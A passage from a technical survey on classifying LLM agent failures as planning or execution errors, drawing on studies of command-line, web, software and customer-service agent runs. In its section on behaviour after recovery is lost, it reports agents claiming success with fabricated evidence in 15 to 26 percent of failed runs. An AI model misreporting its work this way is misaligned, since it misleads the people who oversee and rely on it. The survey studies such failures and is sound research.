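The message means that the `sudo` program is missing, not that the agent lacks permission. The agent had the information and drew the wrong conclusion, so under the second question the error is labelled a misreading. Zhao and colleagues call it a "false premise", although their list also includes "output misreading", which they define to cover misinterpreted error messages. Both labels belong to their broader group of epistemic errors, in which the agent misuses information already available to it. That broader label is easier to defend here than either narrow one.

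Zhao and colleagues mark the error at step 2, but the command at that step suggests that step 3 did more damage. `&&` runs the second command only if the first succeeds. The shell reached `sudo`, so `mkdir` must already have created `/srv/shared`. At step 3, the agent abandoned the new directory because it wrongly believed that it could not create it.

Asking the other questions reveals more errors in the same run. The plan at step 3 was unsound even given the agent's mistaken belief that it lacked permission, because a directory under `/tmp` would not have met a request for `/srv/shared`. The agent made an execution error at step 4, when it said it would create the group and users without `sudo` but issued a command that called `sudo` three times. It eventually built the directory in its home folder and checked the access rules there, but not whether the directory was in the right place.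 The misreading is the best main label because it explains why the agent abandoned `/srv/shared`, although it does not explain the error at step 4.

### When the agent states no plan

Some agents write no reasoning that an annotator could use to identify their plan. According to *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), a Qwen3 model that decides to call a tool can generate the opening marker of the call as its first token, so the log contains no reason before the action. Inferring the plan from the action would be circular, because every action would then match its plan and no failure could be labelled an execution error.

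*From Evidence to Action* (2026) avoids the problem by checking what an agent did rather than what it planned. For each task, it defines what evidence the agent must establish before taking a consequential action, and which tool, target and arguments the agent must then use. A program replays the run and checks these requirements without reading hidden reasoning or consulting a judge model. This can show that an agent acted too early or on the wrong target, but not whether a wrong target came from a bad plan or a slip in execution, so the accurate label in such cases is "wrong action, cause unknown".

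Developers can also require the agent to state its decision explicitly. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and compared their stated decisions with their moves. When a simple program extracted the decision from free text, it found a mismatch in 26.4% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When the models had to write their decision on a separate labelled line, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. The program had often picked up a move that the model mentioned and then rejected. A human reader would probably do better, but an annotator who has to guess the plan from loose reasoning may still record execution errors that never happened.

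Wang found more real inconsistency between the reasoning and the stated decision. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning and correctly restated a rule under which it should raise. It then decided to call because the hand had "marginal strength", and it did call. This is a planning error under the third question, not an execution error, because the action matched the decision but the decision did not follow from the model's own figures and rule. Such cases made up 33.4% of the Haiku errors that Wang could interpret, but only 8.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. In almost all of Haiku's cases, the decision was too cautious. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, such cases fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

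### Where the plan ends and the action begins

Whether a choice belongs to the plan or the action depends on the level of detail. "Enter the repository" is a single action in a plan to build a website, but it is also a small plan: find the `.git` folder, work out its parent and move there. In the troubleshooting system Flash, Barke and colleagues followed the steps of the written guide, each of which contained eight smaller steps on average. An error in choosing a smaller step could be faulty execution of the guide or faulty planning within a step.

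Published schemes differ on which errors count as planning errors. When an agent omits a call that a later call depends on, *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) counts a planning error and *SING* counts a tool-use error. They also differ on how to label an agent's choice of the wrong tool when the right one is available. *PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write a full plan before they act, and treats missing verification as a defect of the plan. In one of its examples, an agent asked to identify an actor settled on Richard Griffiths because its plan included no step to check him against every stated condition. If the agent planned one step at a time, an annotator would more naturally record the same omission under the fifth question.

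No level of detail suits every purpose, but annotators should choose one before they start and keep to it. A workable rule is to treat whatever the agent had decided before the call as the plan, and the call with its arguments as the action. Choosing the wrong tool is then a planning error, while a wrong digit in an order number is an execution error if the agent had already settled on the correct number.

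### When the reasoning may not explain the action

Even a clearly stated plan may not have produced the action. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how two open reasoning models decide whether to call a tool. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the decision from the model's internal activations. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probe scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

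The researchers then altered the activations to push the model towards or away from a tool call. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions in reasoning mode, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the push. An unrelated alteration of similar size reversed none. In one case the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only tool available set the volume. The unaltered model explained that it could not play music, but the altered model produced reasoning that led it to set the volume to 100. An annotator who saw only the altered model's log would reasonably label it a bad plan or a misunderstanding of the tool, and could not tell from it that the researchers had pushed the model towards the call.

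In other experiments, the written reasoning controlled the action. In the file-locking task, Mouseli and Moayedi replaced the agent's reasoning with reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different. The agent followed the replacement, even though its own history contradicted it. Filler text of the same length did not provide the benefit of real reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that the role of written reasoning can depend on whether the model reasons before answering. When its model reasoned first, there was little sign of a decision about whether to intervene until near the end of the reasoning. When the model answered directly, the decision was readable from its activations at the start.

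Okcu and colleagues found some of both in their maze. The model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through its reasoning, and almost always before the model stated a choice. Yet when they inserted reasoning from another decision, the model's move tended to follow the inserted text. They also describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and chose it anyway.

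These results may be compatible. The model had to work out the locks from a series of events, and writing the steps down probably helped. Whether to call a tool is often obvious from the request, so the model can decide first and explain afterwards. All of these experiments involve narrow choices, mostly by small models, so they don't show how often a large agent's reasoning misleads an annotator over a long task.

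Annotators can still reduce the problem by recording the evidence for each answer. In the `sudo` log, the output of step 2 proves that the agent could create the directory, and the later commands show that it went elsewhere. Neither fact depends on what the agent wrote. But the annotator can only infer from the agent's own explanation that it went elsewhere because it misread the error message, and should mark that reason as less certain.

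## What do large studies of failed runs find?

In the large studies, agents seldom fail because they garbled a command. More often, they act on something false or overlook something they were told. It is much less clear how often they fail because of bad planning. The shares below range from about 6% to 86%, and a good part of that range comes from differences in how each team defined and counted its labels.

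### A study of 1,794 command-line runs

Zhao and colleagues, who published the `cd` and `sudo` logs, used Terminal-Bench, a collection of 240 command-line tasks for agents. An automatic test checks the final state of the machine and gives no credit for intermediate steps. The team paired seven models with three scaffolds and kept the 89 tasks that all 21 pairings had covered. This left 1,794 runs, of which 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed. The runs contained more than 63,000 steps in total.

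Three of the seven models were closed (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4), and the other four have downloadable weights (Devstral 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 Instruct and Qwen3 Coder 480B). All seven date from 2025, and there are now newer models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Pass rates ranged from 19% to 45%, depending on the pairing.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then read each failed run and decided the final labels. They agreed closely on the root cause (κ = 0.83), though seeing the same draft may have biased them towards the same answer. The team also excluded runs that timed out or ended abnormally, so agents that looped until they timed out are probably rarer in this data than in practice.

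In each failed run, the annotators marked three steps:

- The decisive error, which determined the outcome. The median is step 7.
- The loss of recovery, after which the agent never got back on course. The median is about step 12.
- The first visible sign that something was wrong. The median is about step 16.

The median failed run lasts 27 steps, so the decisive error typically comes about a quarter of the way in. Measured within each run, the median gap between the decisive error and the loss of recovery is one step. The five-step difference between the medians for these two events therefore overstates how long an agent usually has to save the run. About 39% of decisive errors leave no steps for recovery, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

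"Lost" here means only that the agent did not recover. Zhao and colleagues say themselves that they don't know whether recovery was impossible.

The study also tested whether a monitor could catch these failures in time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening parts of 600 runs and judged whether recovery was already impossible. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the unrecoverable runs when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the requirements. For ignored requirements, the figure rose from 3% to 22%, which makes sense because a monitor can't spot a skipped requirement without knowing what it was. The monitor flagged at most 8.7% of failures while recovery was still possible.

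### How many of the root causes are planning errors?

The annotators assigned each decisive error to one of nine root causes. The last two columns of the table are a regrouping for comparison that Zhao and colleagues did not make.

| Root cause | What happened | Share of failed runs | Planning, narrow meaning | Planning, broad meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | The agent acted on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% | no | yes |
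| Specification neglect | It ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% | no | yes |
| Output misreading | It misinterpreted a command's output | 4.4% | no | no |
| Ignored signal | It carried on despite contrary evidence | 4.1% | no | yes |
| Premature action | It acted before making basic checks | 3.7% | no | yes |
| Knowledge gap | It lacked knowledge of the subject or the tool | 24.0% | yes | yes |
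| Capability limitation | It chose a reasonable strategy but carried it out wrongly | 8.8% | no | no |
| Environment blocker | Something external stopped it | 8.8% | no | no |
| Other | Anything else | 0.6% | no | no |
| **Total** | | | **24.0%** | **77.4%** |

The first five causes, the epistemic errors, make up 57.9% of failures, compared with 32.8% for the two kinds of missing competence. Epistemic errors were the largest group in all 21 pairings, with shares between 44% and 80%.

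None of the nine causes is simply "bad plan", so anyone who wants a figure for planning has to regroup them. The narrow meaning follows the guide by Sun and colleagues, in which the agent sees the situation correctly but cannot form a sound plan. Only the knowledge gap comes close, because that guide counts missing knowledge of the software as a planning error. The broad meaning covers every error in deciding what to do, including decisions that rest on a false belief or a forgotten requirement:

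30.7 + 14.9 + 4.1 + 3.7 + 24.0 = 77.4%

Planning errors therefore make up 24% of the 1,184 failures under the narrow meaning and 77% under the broad one. Execution errors make up 8.8% under both, since only the capability limitation describes a sound strategy carried out badly. The ratio of planning errors to execution errors is a little under three to one under the narrow meaning and almost nine to one under the broad one.

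Under a stricter definition of planning, its share would fall to zero. Sinha and colleagues treat knowledge as separate from both planning and execution, and if the knowledge gap is counted as knowledge, no planning errors remain in the table. That would not show that these agents plan perfectly, because the list has no label for an agent that knows everything it needs and still chooses badly. Annotators had to put any such run under another heading.

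### What agents do once recovery is lost

Zhao and colleagues also recorded how each failed agent spent most of its remaining steps.

| Main behaviour after recovery is lost | Share of failed runs | Share of all wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
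| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Fabrication was the main behaviour in 15% of failed runs but occurred at some point in 26%. In 84% of the runs where it occurred, it began at or after the point where the agent could no longer recover. Fabricated success is thus mostly a consequence of failure. An annotator who labelled each run by its last error would report fabrication much more often and miss what had gone wrong earlier.

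Of the successful runs, 71% also contained at least one error from which the agent recovered, so the presence of an error is a weak predictor of the outcome. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that even in failed runs, agents recovered from many errors. Its annotators marked 381 errors in 50 runs from earlier collections, or 7.62 per run. The agents later repaired 61.9% of the errors other than the one critical error in each run.

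In the command-line study, the response to warnings seems to separate success from failure. Error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones, but 92% of successful agents responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of failed agents. Part of that gap comes from the comparison itself, because in a failed run the first visible sign often arrives after recovery is lost, when a response no longer counts. A successful run has no such deadline, so the true difference in attentiveness is probably smaller than the percentages suggest.

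### Failures that begin outside the agent

External blockers account for only 8.8% of failures in the command-line study. The causes that Barke and colleagues assigned to 170 failed runs give a different picture. The table converts their percentages into numbers of runs:

| Root cause | τ-bench (39 runs) | Flash (42 runs) | Magentic-One (44 runs) | Earlier collections (45 runs) | All (170 runs) |
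|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction or plan adherence failure | 8 | 10 | 8 | 15 | 41 |
| Invention of new information | 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 17 |
| Invalid invocation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | 8 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 52 |
| Intent–plan misalignment | 6 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Under-specified user intent | 13 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Intent not supported | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Guardrails triggered | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
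| System failure | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| **Last four causes together** | **16 (41.0%)** | **14 (33.3%)** | **13 (29.5%)** | **2 (4.4%)** | **45 (26%)** |

(The published percentages for the earlier collections leave one of the 45 runs unaccounted for.)

The last four causes, which are an unclear request, a missing tool, blocked access and a broken service, lie wholly or partly outside the agent. They account for 45 of the 170 failures, or 26%. But an agent can often ask about an unclear request, so it may be partly to blame when it doesn't. Excluding unclear requests reduces the total to 24 failures, or 14%. The share falls most on τ-bench, the retail help desk, from 41.0% to 7.7%.

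The task explains much of the variation between columns. Magentic-One works on the open web, and sites blocking its access caused a fifth of its failures. Flash has no intent–plan misalignment, probably because its agents follow an existing troubleshooting guide and do little planning of their own. The model matters too, and the τ-bench runs used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

Misinterpreted tool output is the largest or joint largest of the agent's own errors in all four groups. In the command-line study, output misreading accounts for 4.4%. Some of this difference must come from the labels, since that study counts the misreading in the `sudo` run as a false premise. If every false premise and every ignored signal also began with a misread result, the share would be 39.2%. That is an upper limit, but the two sets of agents may be more alike than they appear from the 4.4% figure.

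### One software study, two planning shares

In *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) divided failures into planning, execution and verification. They had agents build 50 Python projects from written requirements. They then took 1,000 requirements that Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed to meet and traced each failure to a stage of the work. A language model proposed the labels, and people refined them.

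They attributed 55.8% of these failures to planning, 38.6% to execution and 5.7% to verification. The planning failures were overlooked requirements (27.9%), misunderstood or oversimplified requirements (22.2%) and flawed architecture (5.6%). Zhao and colleagues would classify overlooked requirements as specification neglect, a type of epistemic error. Under the narrow meaning of planning, only flawed architecture clearly counts, so the planning share falls to 5.6%.

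The execution figure depends just as much on the counting method. More than half of it, 21.0 points, comes from features that failed because they relied on another broken feature. One broken component can make many requirements fail, and each counts separately. Without these knock-on failures, planning's share rises to 71% and execution's drops to 22%.

The setup may also have inflated the planning share. Zeng and colleagues compared a single agent, a developer followed by a tester, and a designer followed by a developer and a tester. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the designer version left the most requirements unmet, at 27.6 per project compared with 21.9 for the single agent and 16.1 for the developer and tester. If cases were sampled in proportion to these numbers, 42% would come from the designer version. The team attributes the designer version's result to the developer agent relying on the designer's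 flawed plan over the original requirements. If so, the 55.8% partly reflects a workflow that people building agents could avoid.

### Counts on newer models

*TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues) analysed the largest set of runs, around 10,000 from four benchmarks. The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Kimi-K2.5 and some older and smaller ones. The paper sorts failures into action–plan failures, monitoring failures and failures to evaluate the outcome, and reports that certain patterns recur across benchmarks and model families. This supports the view that agents need to get better at tracking their own progress. It doesn't show how many failures come from planning and how many from execution, because the first category combines plans and actions.

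*LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 100 proposals for substantial changes to large software systems. It covered 28 pairings of a model and a scaffold, using Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax M3. The best pairings completed 14% of the tasks.

The team divided each analysable failure among seven phases, in proportion to its confidence that each had contributed. On average, a pairing had about 93 such failures, of which finding the right code accounted for 30.9 and editing it for 25.3. Averaging the published figures for task planning gives 5.2, or about 6% of the total.

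That is among the lowest planning shares in any of these studies, but in most of the failures under "finding the right code", the agent changed some of the necessary files and missed others. It could have missed them because it searched badly, planned badly or stopped early. Counting understanding the requirements and finding the code as part of planning raises the share to about 45%. The detection method also matters, because fixed rules picked up missing files and other visible signs, while a judge model had to recognise bad planning, which is harder to see.

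Peng and colleagues found some evidence that the missing information mattered. When they gave Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code scaffold a list of the relevant files and interfaces, it completed 34% of the tasks instead of 14%. It still failed about two thirds of them, so not knowing where to work was only part of the difficulty.

At the other extreme, Sun and colleagues studied computer-operating agents, including 2026 models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and tagged 86% of their failed runs with a reasoning-and-planning error. The figure is high partly because a run could receive several tags and the category includes loops and stopping too early.

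*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) studied pairs of agents in which a planner sets subgoals and an actor carries them out. It tested models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on grid puzzles. In 85.0% of failed runs, the two agents disagreed at least once about the state of the puzzle. The actor departed from its subgoal in 31.1% of failed runs, and weak planning or execution ability appeared in only 8.4%.

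A run counts towards the 85.0% if it contains even one disagreement, so the figure alone does not show that disagreements caused the failures. The team got stronger evidence from an intervention. When they gave correct facts about the puzzle to GPT-5.6 Sol as planner and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra as actor, success rose from 47.2% to 84.1%. But correct facts would also help two agents that agreed on something false, so the experiment shows that accurate beliefs matter a great deal but is weaker evidence that agreement itself matters.

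### Which patterns hold across studies?

The most consistent finding is that malformed calls are rare. Barke and colleagues identified an invalid call as the critical failure in one of 170 runs, and in *LoLBench* tool use accounts for at most 1.5 failures per pairing. *GISAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of mapping tasks, attributes 7.8% of 1,381 wrong runs to errors inside a single call. Better checks on the format of calls would therefore fix few of these failures.

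Problems with information recur almost as widely, but the studies describe them differently: false premises at the command line, misinterpreted results in the AgentRx runs, overlooked requirements in the software study and missed files in *LoLBench*. Qi, Yin and colleagues place the critical error in a reasoning phase in 60.7% of 400 failed customer-service runs and 57.1% of 86 failed coding runs, and suggest that agents mainly misinterpret the information they have gathered. These categories are too different to average, but in all of them the agent misunderstood the task or its surroundings, or understood them only in part. Whether the resulting decision counts as a planning error depends largely on how the term is defined.

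The timing of the decisive error varies with the task. Zhao and colleagues found that it came early, but in the runs that Qi, Yin and colleagues annotated, it often came in the middle or later. Those agents had to question a customer or explore a repository before they could make the important decision. The timing also depends on which step the annotators look for. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) marks the earliest departure that led to the failure, which can come before the step whose correction would have saved the run. In 40 of the 95 failed runs it covers, that departure was a decision.

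A model's typical failures can also change with its scaffold, so a failure profile measured in one scaffold is a poor guide to the same model in another. In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) ran three small coding models in six scaffolds and examined 1,100 failures. A model's most common failures in one scaffold were not always its most common in another. Success rates also changed sharply. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 63 of 100 tasks in OpenHands and 22 in SWE-agent, while GLM-4.7-Flash did better in SWE-agent. Peng and colleagues saw a similar effect with newer models. For the four models that ran in every scaffold, 11.8 to 16.2 more failures per 100 tasks were attributed to finding the right code in Codex than in Claude Code.

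The completeness of any such profile also depends on how willing annotators are to leave a failure unexplained. In the command-line study, only 0.6% of failures were labeled "other". In the mapping benchmark, almost 45% were left open: in 14.1% of wrong runs the agent performed every required operation in a valid order and still got the wrong output, 13.8% were on tasks that every model failed in the same way, and 16.8% fitted no mechanism. The difference is partly due to the evidence, since the mapping analysis relied on the sequence of tool names, while Zhao and colleagues' annotators read complete logs. But when nearly every run is assigned a cause, some of those causes may also be doubtful guesses.

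## Can an experiment separate planning from execution?

Researchers can partly separate planning from execution by holding one of them fixed. Usually they give the agent a correct plan and measure how often it still fails. This avoids guessing the agent's plan from its log, but the result depends on how much the supplied plan leaves for the agent to decide. The gains from better planning and better execution also may not add up to the total number of failures.

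### A task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires almost no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total that starts at zero, and reports the new total. In one example, the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), so the first answer is 57. The next two, "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), bring the total to −39.

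The words serve as the plan because they determine what to look up and in what order. The dictionary supplies the knowledge, so the model only has to execute the plan.

In this experiment, Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters received one word per turn and had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The models stayed almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers. They did worse when they had to keep a running total, and worse still when they also had to look up the numbers.

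A simple formula shows why long tasks are so unforgiving. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes *H* steps without error with probability *p* multiplied by itself *H* times. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate *s* gives the longest task that the model can complete at that rate:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%:

- At 99% accuracy per step, H = ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) ≈ 69 steps.
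- At 99.9% accuracy per step, H = ln(0.5) / ln(0.999) ≈ 693 steps.

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely change its score on a test of single questions, but it makes the task the model can manage about ten times as long. A model that fails a long task may therefore have a good plan and a low error rate. Sinha and colleagues blame execution for failures that others attribute to poor reasoning, because the models in their experiments had followed the right plan for many steps before failing.

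The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. The first assumption failed in the dictionary task. Qwen3-32B started out almost perfect but dropped below 50% within 15 turns. A constant accuracy would have to be about 95.5% or lower to produce that drop, so the model's accuracy must have fallen during the run.

### How past errors affect later steps

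Accuracy could fall because the conversation gets longer, or because the model sees its own earlier mistakes. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, controlling what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added the right amount to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

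Both explanations were partly right. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect the team calls self-conditioning. Much larger models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed almost perfect with a correct history but still did worse when it contained errors.

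Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3's thinking models, which learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or deleting their earlier reasoning from the conversation may have helped. Asking the Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Asking models to check their previous total had mixed results, partly because the checks filled up the context and contained errors.

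Reasoning also increased how many numbers a model could add in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six at the required 80% accuracy. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. If the formula applies here, GPT-5 was right on about 99.99% of steps and Claude Sonnet 4 on 99.95%, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points per step made GPT-5's limit five times as long.

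These scores date from 2025 and are a poor guide to what current models can do. The change from direct answers to trained reasoning matters more for diagnosis, because it shows that self-conditioning is avoidable in language models. A developer who suspects it in an agent can test for it, for example by correcting the errors in the agent's history and seeing whether later steps improve.

Self-conditioning is also harder to identify outside the dictionary task. Sinha and colleagues searched the annotated failures from *AgentDebug* for descriptions of agents that repeated earlier mistakes, and estimated that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of GAIA failures, 33% of WebShop failures and 48% of ALFWorld failures. Some of the matching labels described an inefficient plan, so an early execution error in a real agent can lead to a bad plan later. The dictionary task cannot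 show this because it supplies the plan at every turn.

### Human plans for web agents

Websites are a more realistic test because an agent has to find its way through pages it has not seen. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) used 104 tasks on live websites from the Mind2Web-Live benchmark. Experts had already marked the intermediate goals each task required. The team used GPT-5 nano to turn these goals into short written plans, corrected the plans by hand, and gave them to agents.

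Even with these human-based plans, an agent running on GPT-5 nano completed every subgoal in 38.5% of cases and the whole task in 36.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29.2% of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%. These figures are approximate because GPT-5 nano also judged whether the agents had succeeded. When the researchers checked samples of 50, they agreed with 82% of its verdicts on subgoals and 86% on whole tasks.

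Aghzal and colleagues also had the model write its own plans in two forms, ordinary English and the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation that states what must be true before and after each action. The human plans worked better than the English ones but only slightly better than the PDDL ones. The English plans omitted only 4.2% of the human steps, but 29.4% of their own steps were padding that matched nothing in the human plan.

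The team concludes that execution is the main bottleneck. Most tasks did fail even with a plan that people had checked. 34.2% of the agent's actions left the page unchanged, and 32% of its attempts to jump straight to a link led to pages that did not exist. Claude Opus 5, a larger and newer model, showed a similar pattern in *LoLBench*, where it failed most of its software tasks even with a list of the relevant files.

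However, "execution" in the web study includes many small planning decisions. The human plans averaged about three subgoals and took about seven actions to carry out, and the agent had to choose those actions itself. Choosing the wrong page to look for a product would count as an execution failure in the study, but an annotator who treats every decision before a call as part of the plan would record a planning error. The experiment shows that good high-level plans are not enough, but some of the remaining failures may still be planning errors rather than slips.

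Planning and execution were closely connected in one run, where the agent had to find deals for the Great Escape park on the Six Flags website. Its PDDL plan was to open the deals section, select the park and extract the deals, but it failed all three times it tried to choose the park from a menu. The human plan started at the park's own page, which might have avoided the menu, so the agent's plan may have contributed to what looks like an execution failure.

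Some of the invalid actions also came from the scaffold. The agent's actions were invalid 34% of the time when it had to write out each action and its target, and 2% of the time when it could choose from a numbered list of possible actions. With the list, however, the agent tended to pick an arbitrary item when it was uncertain.

Aghzal and colleagues then let the agent make a new plan after a failed attempt, using the record of what it had already tried. One round of replanning substantially increased subgoal completion and task success for GPT-5 nano but helped Gemini 2.5 Flash very little. Part of the improvement may have come just from having a second attempt. Giving the agent a second attempt with its original plan would show how much the new plan contributed.

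The new plans worked better even though they resembled the human plans less. Exact matches with human steps fell from 60.6% to 56.1% in the English plans, and the share of missing human steps rose from 2.2% to 14.5% in the PDDL plans. Some of those omissions probably didn't matter, because the agent had instructions to leave out steps it had already completed.

### Scoring the plan without running it

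Another approach is to judge a plan before anyone carries it out. *Agent Planning Benchmark* contains 4,209 cases from 22 fields. The tasks include writing a complete plan for a long task and choosing the next action in a partly completed run. A judge model decides whether each plan is correct and also grades it between 0 and 1, so a plan that misses one constraint can score higher than a hopeless one.

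GPT-5 produced a correct complete plan in 74.5% of cases, compared with 19.5% for GPT-4o. These scores also depend on which tools the models are given. In a matched set of cases, GPT-5's rate fell from 77.3% to 55.4% when the researchers added irrelevant tools to its list.

To see whether the scores matter in practice, the team ran three models on 200 tasks from ToolSandbox, a simulated tool-use environment, and 200 from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Each model did the tasks without writing a plan, with its own first plan, and with a plan it had revised after criticism from Gemini 3 Pro. The ToolSandbox score is a percentage that measures how closely a run matches the expected one, and the τ²-bench score is the average reward per task.

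| Environment and model | Correct plans, first → revised | Score without a plan | Score with first plan | Score with revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, GPT-4o | 61.5% → 84.5% | 76.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 |
| ToolSandbox, Qwen3-VL-235B | 75.5% → 88.0% | 80.7 | 79.1 | 84.6 |
| ToolSandbox, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.5% → 92.0% | 85.5 | 86.0 | 89.4 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4o | 35.0% → 65.5% | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
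| τ²-bench, Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5% → 62.5% | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| τ²-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0% → 83.5% | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The revised plans improved execution in all six comparisons, which is good evidence that the benchmark measures something useful. But execution improved much less than the plans did, and the size of one gain did not predict the size of the other. On τ²-bench, GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-235B each gained about 30 percentage points in plan correctness, but GPT-4o's reward rose by 0.07 and Qwen's by 0.03.

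The plan scores probably overstate the real improvement. Gemini 3 Pro based its criticism on the benchmark's grading criteria, so the models were revising their plans to meet the same criteria the judge would use to score them. Gemini 3 Pro is also a much better planner than the three models it criticised, and its comments may have passed on some of its knowledge even though it was instructed not to leak hidden information.

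A correct initial plan was also neither necessary nor sufficient for success, since agents can repair a poor plan as they go or spoil a good one. If each τ²-bench task earns a reward of either 0 or 1, GPT-4o succeeded in 56% of tasks but had correct first plans in only 35%, so it must have succeeded in at least 21% of tasks with a plan that the judge had rejected. On the same assumption, Gemini 2.5 Flash had correct revised plans in 83.5% of tasks but succeeded in only 69%, so it must have failed at least 14.5% of tasks with a correct plan.

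### Why the two gains need not add up

A complete experiment would vary both planning and execution. It would have the agent carry out its own plan and a supplied one, and compare the results with those of a person or program that carries out every step of the same two plans correctly.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. Its plans are sound in 60 of them, it would carry out a sound plan correctly in 50, and the two are independent. It succeeds only when both go well. These invented figures give the following numbers of successful tasks:

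| | Agent's own execution | Supplied execution |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own plan | 30 | 60 |
| Supplied plan | 50 | 100 |

The agent fails 70 tasks on its own. Supplying the plan fixes 20 of these failures, and supplying the execution fixes another 30. In the remaining 20, both the plan and the execution were faulty, so correcting only one would not have helped.

In general, if *a* is the share of sound plans and *b* is the share of correct executions, the two separate gains fall short of the total failure rate by

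(1 − a)(1 − b)

which here is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20 tasks.

The apparent importance of planning also depends on what the developer fixes first. A better plan adds 20 successes while the agent's execution is still poor, but 40 once execution is perfect. A team that tries a better planner first and sees a small gain might abandon a change that would help more after it fixes execution. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages the gains over both orders and attributes 30 failures to planning and 40 to execution. These shares add up to 70, but how to divide the failures that needed both corrections is a matter of convention.

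The gains from better planning and better execution, measured separately, can also add up to more than the gain from improving both. In the Great Escape run, a plan that avoided the menu might have prevented the failure, and so might an agent that could operate the menu. If either would have worked, an experiment that tested each remedy separately would count the same failure twice.

None of the three studies fills in all four cells for the same tasks. Aghzal and colleagues compare different plans but leave execution to the agent, and *Agent Planning Benchmark* does the same. The dictionary task supplies the plan and measures only the agent's execution. Supplying execution is difficult because a sensible person following a bad plan will often correct it along the way, so the experimenter would have to insist that they follow it literally.

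### What a supplied plan changes

A supplied plan may be easier to follow than one the agent would write. It may also give the agent information. A person who writes "use the size filter" tells the agent that the site has one, so some of the resulting gain comes from knowledge rather than planning. A more detailed plan can also make the same agent look better at execution. When the generated plans in the web study split a subgoal into smaller ones, 68% of the splits in the English plans and 73% in the PDDL plans made a previously unachievable subgoal achievable.

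These problems weaken claims about exact shares more than they weaken the basic finding. An agent's failure despite an unusually clear plan is stronger evidence of an execution problem. But a large gain from a very detailed plan is weak evidence that the agent's own planning was at fault, because the plan may include work that would otherwise have counted as execution. Researchers could check this by supplying plans at several levels of detail and comparing the results.

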